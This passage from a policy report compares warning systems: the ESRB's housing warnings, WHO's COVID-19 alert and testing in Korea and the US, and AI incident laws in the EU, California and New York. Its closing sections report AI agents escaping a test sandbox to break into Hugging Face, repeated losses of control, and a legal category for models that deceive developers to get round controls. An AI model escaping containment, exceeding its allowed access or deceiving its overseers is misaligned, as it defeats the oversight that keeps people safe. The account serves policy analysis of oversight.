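| Recommendation to the PRA or FCA | FPC | Comply, or give reasons if the FPC requires it |
| Direction to the PRA or FCA | FPC | Comply as soon as reasonably practicable |

The ESRB saw early on that national authorities might receive its warnings without being able to act on them. In December 2011 it recommended that every member state designate in national law an authority responsible for system-wide financial risk, and give it the tools it needed, by mid-2013. Most countries did so within a few years, but Spain created its authority only in 2019 and Italy in a decree of December 2023, ten years late. Both countries' central banks already held some of the relevant powers under EU banking law, so the delay left them with a weaker system rather than none. It still shows that a government can leave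 a duty to act or explain unmet for years.

In November 2016 the ESRB published warnings about home loans and house prices in Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In 2019 it sent recommendations to all of these countries except Austria and the United Kingdom, and first warnings to Czechia, France, Germany, Iceland and Norway. In early 2022 it published recommendations to Austria and Germany and warned five more countries.

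The obvious advice in 2016 would have been to cap mortgages relative to the home's value or the borrower's income, but Luxembourg's authorities had no legal power to do so. The government introduced a bill in late 2017, and parliament passed it in December 2019. The first limits, which ranged from 80% of the property's value for landlords to 100% for first-time buyers, took effect in January 2021, more than four years after the warning. House prices had risen throughout that time.

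Germany's supervisor was limited partly by law and partly by its own choice. A 2017 law let it cap mortgages relative to property value, but the legislature had left out the income-based limits that a German expert committee had also proposed. When the supervisor acted on housing risks in January 2022, it required banks to hold more capital but did not use the loan cap. That may have been sound judgement, since extra capital protects banks without shutting buyers out of the market, though it does less to protect households from taking on too much debt.

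### Whether authorities use the powers they have

In 2014, staff of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) issued guidance with three criteria for judging such bodies: willingness to act, ability to act, and cooperation between authorities. Willingness needs deliberate support because tightening immediately imposes costs on identifiable borrowers and banks. A clear objective and a duty to account for decisions make it harder to keep delaying. Ability covers information and legal powers, and the staff rank those powers from hard (the body controls the tool itself) through semi-hard (it can demand compliance or an explanation) to soft (it can only give opinions and warnings). Cooperation matters because one authority may see a danger that only another can address.

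By this measure, the Bank of England had soft powers in 2007, and the FPC has semi-hard and hard ones. Luxembourg lacked the ability to act in 2016. Britain's exercises also suggest that the criteria depend on each other, because the Treasury was unwilling to spend time on a new law in 2005, which left the authorities unable to act in 2007.

The countercyclical capital buffer shows that authorities can have a power and still not use it in time. The buffer is extra capital that regulators can make banks build up in good years and release in bad ones, so that banks keep lending. Every EU country could legally use it by 2016, but at the start of 2020 most euro-area countries still had it set at zero, so they had nothing to release when the pandemic arrived. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC) had set the British rate at 1% and cut it to zero in March 2020.

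A zero rate may have reflected the rules rather than timidity, since they tied the buffer to excessive credit growth and credit was growing slowly in parts of Europe. But many authorities have since chosen to keep a positive rate even in ordinary times, which suggests they thought the old approach had left them with too little buffer to release in a downturn. Keeping a positive rate also means they don't have to recognise a boom before they act.

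Even after Britain's reform had put new regulators in place, MPs on the Public Administration Committee complained that the Treasury, the Bank and the FCA were running too few simulations of a large bank's collapse. The BBC's *Is the Treasury prepared for the next crash?* reported that the committee was also concerned that the government's National Risk Register included pandemic flu but not a financial meltdown.

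## COVID-19 in early 2020: a global alarm that could not compel a response

British regulators can direct banks because Parliament has authority over both. In public health, nobody has such authority over national governments. The World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations' health agency, can warn them all at once. On 30 January 2020 it issued its highest alert about a new coronavirus that had spread from the Chinese city of Wuhan. Governments still made their own decisions about testing, quarantine and borders, and many took no concerted action against COVID-19, the disease the virus causes, until March.

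### What the International Health Regulations allow

WHO issued the alert under the International Health Regulations, which bind 196 states. Governments had spent years revising an older version when SARS reached 29 countries and territories in 2003 and killed 774 people. They adopted the new version in 2005, and it took effect in 2007. The regulations combine mandatory reporting by states with emergency declarations by WHO, a model that some people want to copy for AI.

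Under WHO's *International Health Regulations* (2005), a state must assess unusual outbreaks on its territory against four conditions: serious public health impact, unusual or unexpected character, significant risk of international spread, and significant risk of travel or trade restrictions. If an outbreak meets at least two, the state must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO can also follow up news stories and other unofficial reports, but it must first ask the state concerned to verify them. The state has 24 hours to give an initial reply.

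WHO's Director-General decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", meaning an extraordinary event that endangers other states through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response. The Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak began and hears from an Emergency Committee of outside experts, which should include at least one expert nominated by that state. The committee's role is only advisory, and in 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over mpox although the committee had not agreed on one.

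A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, such as tracing patients' contacts or screening travellers. The Regulations define these as "non-binding advice", and they expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. WHO can offer to send experts to an outbreak, but can send them only if the government agrees. If the government refuses, WHO can share what it knows with other states. WHO cannot punish a government that ignores its advice or breaks the rules. Disputes between states go to binding arbitration only if both sides have accepted it.

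The Regulations contain something close to a duty to act or explain, but it applies to governments that go further than WHO advises, not to those that do less. A state that refuses entry to foreign travellers, or delays them for more than 24 hours, must give WHO its scientific reasons, and WHO may ask it to reconsider.

### From the first reports to the declaration

Information travelled quickly at first. On 30 December 2019 Wuhan's health authority sent hospitals two urgent notices about pneumonia of unknown cause. WHO learned of the outbreak the next day in three ways: an email from Taiwan's disease control agency, an online monitoring service that had picked up a Chinese news story, and a public bulletin that WHO staff in China noticed. This account comes from *COVID-19* (2021), the report of the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which WHO set up at its member states'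 request.

WHO asked China for information on 1 January and formally requested verification on 3 January, when Chinese officials described 44 cases. It alerted all governments on 5 January. The virus's genetic sequence became public on 11 January, which allowed laboratories elsewhere to design tests. WHO's first mission did not reach Wuhan until 20 January, five days after China agreed to the visit. That day Chinese experts confirmed on national television that the virus was passing from person to person. Wuhan went into lockdown on 23 January.

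The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January. Its members had "divergent views" on whether the outbreak was an international emergency, according to the official statement reprinted in MLO's *WHO issues statement regarding coronavirus outbreak* (2020). China then had 557 confirmed cases. Tedros could have declared an emergency anyway, but he waited, travelled to China and reconvened the committee. On 30 January it recommended declaring an emergency, and he did. By then, there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China.

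The Independent Panel thought the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an international emergency by 22 January, eight days before WHO declared one. It also thought WHO could have told governments earlier to assume that the virus spread between people. WHO had mentioned the possibility, but it based its advice on the balance of existing evidence, as the Regulations encouraged. Meyer and Otto's complaint that researchers take the quality of warnings for granted is therefore partly justified here, but only for the first three weeks of January.

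### The lost month

In the alert of 30 January, the committee wrote that it was "still possible to interrupt virus spread" if countries detected cases early, isolated and treated patients, traced their contacts and promoted social distancing. Only a minority of governments adopted comprehensive measures, and the Independent Panel called February 2020 "a lost month".

It gave two explanations: governments did not fully appreciate the threat or know how to respond, and waiting seemed less burdensome than acting while the danger was uncertain. The case counts made waiting look more reasonable than it was. Most patients identified outside China had recently been there, partly because officials at first tested only people who had symptoms and had recently travelled from Wuhan. A country with local transmission could therefore keep finding only imported cases.

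Many people also did not realise that WHO had already issued its highest level of alert. They pressed it to call the outbreak a pandemic, a word the Regulations did not use. WHO did so on 11 March, when there were 118,000 reported cases in 114 countries, and said it was alarmed by the level of inaction. The announcement had no legal effect. Many governments began to act at about that time, but hospitals in some of their countries were already filling up, so it is hard to say how much the announcement influenced them.

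Most governments made poor use of the 41 days between the declaration and 11 March. An earlier declaration in January would have given them more time, but perhaps only eight days. WHO's lack of power does not explain why governments did not use their own powers. Many could have acted in February without new laws. Two-thirds of countries had reported having full legislation and funding for health emergencies, though these were self-assessments and probably too generous.

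### South Korea and the United States

South Korea and the United States both confirmed their first cases on 20 January, received the same alert ten days later, and had laws that let regulators approve tests quickly in an emergency. Korea had changed its law after a 2015 outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), another coronavirus disease, so that laboratories could use tests that had not gone through full licensing. That outbreak caused 185 cases and 38 deaths, and cost the country $2.6 billion in lost tourism and $1 billion in response costs, according to the Independent Panel. Korea also prepared private laboratories to run the tests, and in December 2019 its health officials rehearsed an outbreak of an unknown coronavirus brought home from China by a family.

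On 27 January 2020, when Korea had four confirmed cases, officials met more than 20 medical companies at Seoul's main railway station and promised fast approval for a working test. They authorised the first kit on 4 February and a second on 12 February. By the end of the month Korea was testing more than 10,000 people a day, some of them at drive-through sites.

The US government also took formal action quickly. On 31 January the health secretary declared a public health emergency, and the president barred most foreigners who had been in mainland China in the previous 14 days (Congressional Research Service, *COVID-19 and China*, 2020). On 4 February, the same day Korea authorised its first test, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised one designed by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the national public health agency. But the CDC's kits had a faulty component,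 and most state laboratories could not get them to work, so for much of February they had to send samples to the CDC in Atlanta.

Some hospital and university laboratories could have run their own tests. They would not normally have needed the FDA's permission, but the emergency rules required them to apply for it. The FDA relaxed this requirement on 29 February.

| | South Korea | United States |
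|---|---|---|
| First confirmed case | 20 January | 20 January |
| First emergency authorisation of a test | 4 February, for a private company | 4 February, for the CDC |
| Wider supply | Second company authorised on 12 February | Other laboratories allowed to start on 29 February |
| Testing by about 17 March | About 290,000 people | About 60,000 tests |

Korea has about 52 million people and the United States about 330 million, so by mid-March the number tested per 1,000 residents was

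$$\frac{290{,}000}{52{,}000} \approx 5.6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{60{,}000}{330{,}000} \approx 0.18$$

South Korea had tested about 30 times as many people as the United States, relative to population. Some of that difference came from a large outbreak around a church in Daegu, which gave officials thousands of contacts to test. The United States also had outbreaks in February, but with so few tests it was slow to find them.

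The two regulators used the same kind of power on the same day. Korea used it to bring in several manufacturers, and had laboratories ready to run their kits. The United States relied on a single supplier. When that supplier failed, the power to approve tests quickly was of little use because there was no working test to approve, and the emergency rules attached to it reduced the country's usable capacity by keeping other laboratories from helping.

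*Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* puts US deaths in 2020 and 2021 at 1.13 million more than expected, while Korea reported fewer than 6,000 COVID-19 deaths in those two years. These are different measures, and early testing accounts for only part of the gap. Korea also traced contacts intensively, using phone and payment records, and quarantined arrivals. The Independent Panel examined 28 countries and found that responses worked best where it was clear who could make decisions, where agencies and levels of government could coordinate, and where leaders heeded timely scientific advice.

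### Whether preparedness scores predicted performance

In October 2019, two months before the outbreak, the Global Health Security Index ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness and South Korea ninth. The index is an independent academic assessment of how well countries can prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks, and of their health systems, compliance with international norms and exposure to risk. The Joint External Evaluation, a voluntary review by outside experts, scores the capacities that the Regulations require.

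Researchers soon compared both scores with what had happened, and most early results were discouraging. Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that neither score correlated with how quickly countries detected the disease or how many people died. *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* reviews earlier work and reports that several other studies found better-prepared countries had done worse.

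The timing of these comparisons mattered a great deal. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, repeated the comparison for the larger European Union countries and the United Kingdom at several dates. He used the correlation coefficient *r*, which runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when higher scores go with fewer deaths. Early in the pandemic *r* was 0.52, so countries with higher scores had higher death rates. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 *r* had fallen to −0.55. A correlation of that size means that differences in the index account for

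$$(-0.55)^2 \approx 0.30$$

or about 30%, of the variation in death rates between these countries. The early result may have reflected where the virus arrived first, since Europe's well-connected countries tend to score well.

Countries also differ widely in how carefully they count cases and deaths, and a government that tests little will report few infections. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* adjusted for this by using estimates of actual infections instead of reported cases, and it also accounted for national income. The index had no relationship with reported cases 100 days after a country's first case. With estimated infections, a 10% higher score was associated with a 13.5% lower infection rate at 100 days (margin of error from about 5% to 21%) and a 9.1% lower rate at 300 days. The relationship was even stronger for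 the Joint External Evaluation.

Much of the early paradox therefore seems to have come from poor data. The adjusted results are more believable than the raw ones, but they depend on estimated infections and on comparisons between whole countries, which may differ in ways other than income.

Comparing places within one country avoids some of these problems. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) tested two American indices against deaths in the 50 states and the District of Columbia from March to December 2020. In the first of three periods, higher scores on both indices were associated with more reported deaths. In the second, higher scores on one index were associated with lower excess mortality. The study found no other significant association.

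These studies suggest that preparedness helps on average, but that a score poorly predicts what any one government will do. The Independent Panel criticized the indices for giving too little weight to political leadership, trust in government and the ability to adapt quickly. The United States scored zero for public confidence in government on the index but still ranked first overall because of its high scores elsewhere.

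### Repairs since 2020

Reviewers had recommended reforms many times before COVID-19. Between the 2009 flu pandemic and 2021, at least 11 high-level panels and commissions published 16 reports on pandemic preparedness, and governments never carried out most of the recommendations.

The Independent Panel wanted WHO to have the power to publish information about dangerous outbreaks without a government's approval and to visit sites at short notice, according to The Brussels Times' *How to reinforce WHO and make COVID-19 the last pandemic*. Helen Clark, the panel's co-chair and a former prime minister of New Zealand, called the pandemic a possible "Chernobyl moment" for global health and pointed to the powers that the International Atomic Energy Agency gained after that accident, as reported in Devex's *WHO 'needs more powers' says independent panel co-chair Helen Clark*. WHO's member states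 had to agree to any such change, and they granted neither power.

WHO member states amended the International Health Regulations in 2024. The Director-General can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a level above the existing "public health emergency of international concern". It covers a communicable disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so, and that needs a stronger coordinated response. The Director-General can therefore declare one before the worst has happened, and an official term may prevent a repeat of the confusion over the word "pandemic". But the recommendations that come with a declaration are still not binding, so a government that ignored the alarm in February 2020 could lawfully do the same in a pandemic emergency.

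Other amendments may do more. Each state must name a national authority to coordinate how it carries out the Regulations, which makes responsibility within the country clear. A new financing mechanism is meant to help poorer countries build laboratories and surveillance, though it depends on donors. States also created a committee to oversee implementation, but it cannot impose penalties. Under the resolution adopting the amendments, WHO was to help convene the committee's first meeting within a year of their entry into force.

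The second repair is the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty that WHO's members adopted in May 2025. It sets out duties on prevention, research and the supply of vaccines and medicines, but states that WHO may not order governments to impose lockdowns, travel bans or vaccination. Countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing. Under the annex, they would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get access to the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies develop from them.

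WHO members had planned to approve the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit sharing (PABS) in May 2026, but WHO (2026) announced that month that they needed up to another year. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to the sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries fear that companies would then take the data and owe them nothing. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, written for the campaign group Third World Network, Ramakrishnan (2026) described some convergence at the September meeting but no consensus. In November, members reaffirmed the aim of finishing by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

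| Change | What it adds | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Pandemic emergency" | Another alarm level | In force for most states |
| National authorities | Mandate, inside each country | In force for most states |
| Financing mechanism | Capacity, if donors pay | In force for most states |
| Pandemic Agreement | Mandate, as duties on states; no power for WHO to give orders | Adopted, not open for signature |
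| Annex on pathogens and benefits | Capacity: samples, data, vaccines and tests | Under negotiation |
| Publication without consent and short-notice visits | Mandate, for WHO | Not adopted |

The amended Regulations took effect on 19 September 2025, but they apply to only 182 of the 196 states, according to WHO's *International Health Regulations* page. A state that rejects an amendment stays under the earlier text, so WHO would have to handle the next outbreak under two versions of the rules. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty. It left WHO in January 2026, according to *World Health Organization members ask for more time* (2026), and Argentina has announced that it will leave. The United States had been WHO's largest government donor, so its departure left the agency with less money to detect outbreaks and help poorer countries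 respond.

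## AI reporting laws: the European Union compared with California and New York

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to make an AI developer hand over documents, open a model to testers and take it off the European market. The lighter laws in California and New York require developers to report certain dangerous incidents to a state office that has no power to stop a model.

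### Who can raise an alert in Europe

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough that a failure could do serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, guard against cyberattack and report serious incidents (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). The reports go to the AI Office, the European Commission department that enforces these rules.

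The Act also provides for warnings from outside the industry through a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which advises the AI Office and can send it a "qualified alert". Members serve two-year terms and come from fields such as frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. Governments influenced who could join by pressing the Commission to reserve 80% of the seats, or 48, for experts from the EU and four associated countries, with at least one from each member state, according to Zenner (2025) in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus could each supply a suitable specialist. He wanted more people who had tested advanced models independently of the companies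 that build them.

The panel may send an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*). The alert must name a contact at the developer, describe the facts and give the panel's reasons. A 2025 regulation (reproduced in Springlex, 2025) requires at least a simple majority of the members to support it, which means 31 people if all 60 seats are full. Requiring a majority protects companies from one expert's mistake, but it also takes time.

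Engineers and contractors can also warn the Office anonymously through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model can file a formal complaint about its developer. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the general complaints tool excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers, so a member of the public who finds a dangerous flaw has no obvious formal channel.

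### One alert, step by step

Suppose a member of the panel discovers the pathogen flaw from the opening example in a model on sale in the EU, and thirty colleagues agree to send an alert. The Commission must inform the AI Board, on which the member states sit, before it uses its powers, but it does not need the Board's consent.

The Commission does not have to use its powers. The binding text, Article 90, states that it "may" act, and imposes no duty to act or explain like the one governments owe the European Systemic Risk Board. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 163* describes alerts as triggering follow-ups such as investigations, but a recital only explains a law's purpose.

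If the Commission investigates the alert, it can first demand documents and other information under Article 91. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the company must supply, set a deadline and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission could ask for the developer's biological safety tests and records of the flaw.

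Under Article 92, the AI Office can test the model itself. If it is only checking whether a company follows the rules, it must first find that the documents were not enough. After an alert about a risk at Union level, it can go straight to testing once it has consulted the Board. It can demand access through the interface that customers' software uses, or deeper access that includes source code. It can also appoint outside experts, including members of the panel, to do the testing.

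Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to take measures to reduce the risk if the tests have raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at Union level. Where "necessary and appropriate", it can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article calls these requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. The developer can also offer commitments of its own, which the Commission can make binding.

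The Commission must normally give the company at least ten working days to respond before it imposes a measure, but in urgent cases it can act first and hear the company afterwards.

Fines under Article 101 can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes

$$\frac{€15\text{ million}}{0.03} = €500\text{ million}$$

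For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its owner could prove compliance might hurt a company more than a single fine.

The AI Act sets no fixed number of days for the tests or the final decision. To use invented figures, suppose that the panel takes 3 days to vote, the company 5 to provide access, the testers 7 to confirm the flaw, the company 14 calendar days to state its case, and 1 day to withdraw the model:

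$$3 + 5 + 7 + 14 + 1 = 30 \text{ days}$$

If the Commission treats the case as urgent and postpones the hearing, the procedure takes 16 days in total, whereas the malicious user in the opening example needed three. The Commission could shorten each stage, but the procedure is better suited to a danger that builds over weeks.

A withdrawal also applies only to the European market. The same model could stay on sale in the United States, where someone could still use it to grow the pathogen.

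### What the AI Office has done since August 2026

The Commission sent its first formal information requests on 29 August, less than a month after its powers began. Mondaq describes two sets. In the first, the Commission asked developers about safety, security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release. It did not name the recipients, but its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the world's most advanced models. The second went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data.

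In October, Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing answers about safety and security from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones. That figure matches the number of training-data requests in Mondaq's account, so fewer companies may have received safety questions than Arab48 reported. Receiving a request also doesn't mean that the Commission found a company had broken the law.

As of mid-November 2026, the Commission does not appear to have announced any qualified alert, test under Article 92 or fine, so only the first stage of the procedure described above has been tested publicly. The requests show that the Office can ask detailed questions quickly, but not whether it can judge the answers.

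The European AI Office's capacity is harder to assess than its mandate. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but many of them work on research funding, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act. The Commission also invited bids that year for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, which suggests it did not plan to rely only on its own employees for testing. It has published little about how many people can test a frontier model today, or which developers have given them access.

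The panel's experts will directly support enforcement, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, and Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, is its lead scientific adviser. But part-time advisers cannot replace a testing team that already has equipment and access when an alert arrives.

The Office's authority over unreleased models is also uncertain. Virkkunen has argued that the Act's rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Yet the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and a company cannot withdraw a product it has not released. This matters because some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved models that were still being tested.

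### Which European incident duties apply now

Article 55 requires developers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". This duty has applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, so until then the same flaw could trigger a reporting duty in a newer model but not in an older one.

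A voluntary code of practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, specifies the deadlines. A company that follows the code's safety chapter makes a first report within 2 days if its model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. It has 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

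Article 73 separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days. This requirement was due to start in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted its Digital Omnibus, a law that postponed the rules on high-risk systems. Most now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

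Sources conflict on whether the EU's delay of its main rules for high-risk AI systems also delayed Article 73. The article is in a different chapter from those rules, so on one reading it took effect on the original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the EU also delayed the provisions that define them. On the other reading, which seems stronger, the reporting duty applies to nothing until those provisions take effect. A national authority would be unwise to count on reports under Article 73 before December 2027. The delay does not affect the duties on general-purpose models.

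### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, and places extra duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months.

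All developers of such models must report a "critical safety incident". The law recognises four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour.

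A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm, so the pathogen flaw might not count.

In California, the developer must send the report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES) within 15 days of discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which can be a police or public safety agency, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). The urgent warning may reach an agency with no AI expertise. OES also accepts reports from the public through its portal.

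OES reviews developers' reports and can pass them to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or other state agencies, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains. It must weigh the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before it shares them. SB 53 gives OES no power to test a model or to order its developer to fix it or switch it off.

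California's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to report an incident, makes false statements about its risks or breaks its own published framework. The penalty can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $20 billion a year.

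In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, left both requirements out of SB 53, according to Mission Local.

### New York's faster deadline and Illinois's audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text closely follows California's law, but it gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. They report to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. The department has more experience examining reluctant companies than an emergency office does, but it will need AI specialists.

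An early version of the RAISE Act would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Lawmakers removed that ban in their agreement with the governor. The new office can collect reports and write rules, but it cannot take a model off the market.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares three frontier AI laws, including one that Illinois has enacted, SB 315, which adds independent audits. An auditor can check, before anything goes wrong, whether a developer follows its safety framework, while an incident report depends on the developer noticing a problem and deciding that it meets the legal definition of an incident. The value of an audit will depend on how much access the auditor gets and whether anyone acts on a bad result.

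| | European Union | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Who receives reports | AI Office | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Time to report | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life | 72 hours |
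| Can the recipient test the model? | Yes | No | No |
| Can it take the model off the market? | Yes, in the EU | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The American laws may not last in their present form. The federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The order cannot repeal state laws by itself, but Congress could override them, and developers that expect this have less reason to invest in compliance.

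### The incident that SB 53 did not cover

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI told a reporter that it had been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities. But California's SB 53 did not require it to report the intrusion to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

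Nobody died or suffered a known injury, and the damage was apparently far below $1 billion, which rules out three of the four categories. The fourth, deception, comes closer to applying. OpenAI was testing hacking ability with safety filters switched off, and KQED reported that the law excludes tests of this kind. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI designed the test to bring out hacking inside a closed environment, so the exclusion should not cover an escape from it. The state would still have to show that the agents deceived OpenAI and that their conduct revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. No court has ruled on the question.

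The deadline would not have helped anyone stop the attack, because it starts when a developer discovers an incident. OpenAI has said it learned of its role only after Hugging Face told it, days later.

No developer's incident report under SB 53 had become public by mid-November 2026. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because these reports are exempt from California's public records law. OES will publish its first summary in 2027. Johnson (2025) reported for the news site CalMatters that the summary will be anonymous, so readers will not learn which models were involved.

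California Attorney General Rob Bonta could investigate without an SB 53 report. He opened a formal inquiry into the intrusion and served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena at the end of September. On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco, 118 days after it publicly disclosed its part in the attack. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two bodies of law that are much older than SB 53 and prohibit unfair business practices and public nuisances.

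According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to Attorney General Bonta that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company then refused to give details of all these incidents and answered the subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory faces the same problem, and that it had published technical reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with Bonta's office. The court has not yet tested either account.

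A broader reporting duty might have revealed these 80 episodes. Some may have been trivial, but an office that received a short notice of each could have looked for a pattern. In August, OpenAI itself asked for SB 53 to be broadened to cover incidents during training and evaluation, according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Newsom has since signed two bills on AI safeguards and ordered research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

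### Whether reporting works without a power to stop

Reporting laws rest on the assumption that the recipient can respond, as Mengesha and colleagues noted, and critics can fairly question the value of a report when the recipient cannot. If OES received a warning about the pathogen flaw today, it could alert the police, the governor and the federal government, but it could not order the developer to take the model offline. The attorney general could ask a judge for an emergency order, but he would need evidence that the model was dangerous, and SB 53 does not provide the state with testers who could produce that evidence.

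Supporters of SB 53 see its purpose differently. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, argues that lawmakers risk locking in rules that do not work if they act too early, and leaving people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Reports and published frameworks give them evidence for better rules later. The report acknowledges that California still has to ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents and to strengthen independent testing.

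The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* goes further and treats the missing powers as an advantage. It argues that by requiring disclosure instead of approval before release, California leaves developers free to experiment and can base later rules on demonstrated risks. This defence is reasonable when early incidents are small enough to learn from, but much weaker for risks involving pathogens, because the first incident could be an epidemic.

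Published commitments have already proved useful because prosecutors can compare them with a company's conduct. Much of Bonta's case rests on the claim that OpenAI promised strict controls and careful monitoring and did not provide them. SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a description of its safeguards. It also protects employees who report catastrophic risks, so the state may hear about a broken promise from inside the company.

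It is still uncertain whether these reporting laws make developers more careful. OpenAI tightened its controls after July, but it was also facing worldwide publicity and an investigation, and SB 53 had not required it to report the attack. A $1 million penalty is unlikely to worry a large developer much, and anonymous summaries put no pressure on any particular company.

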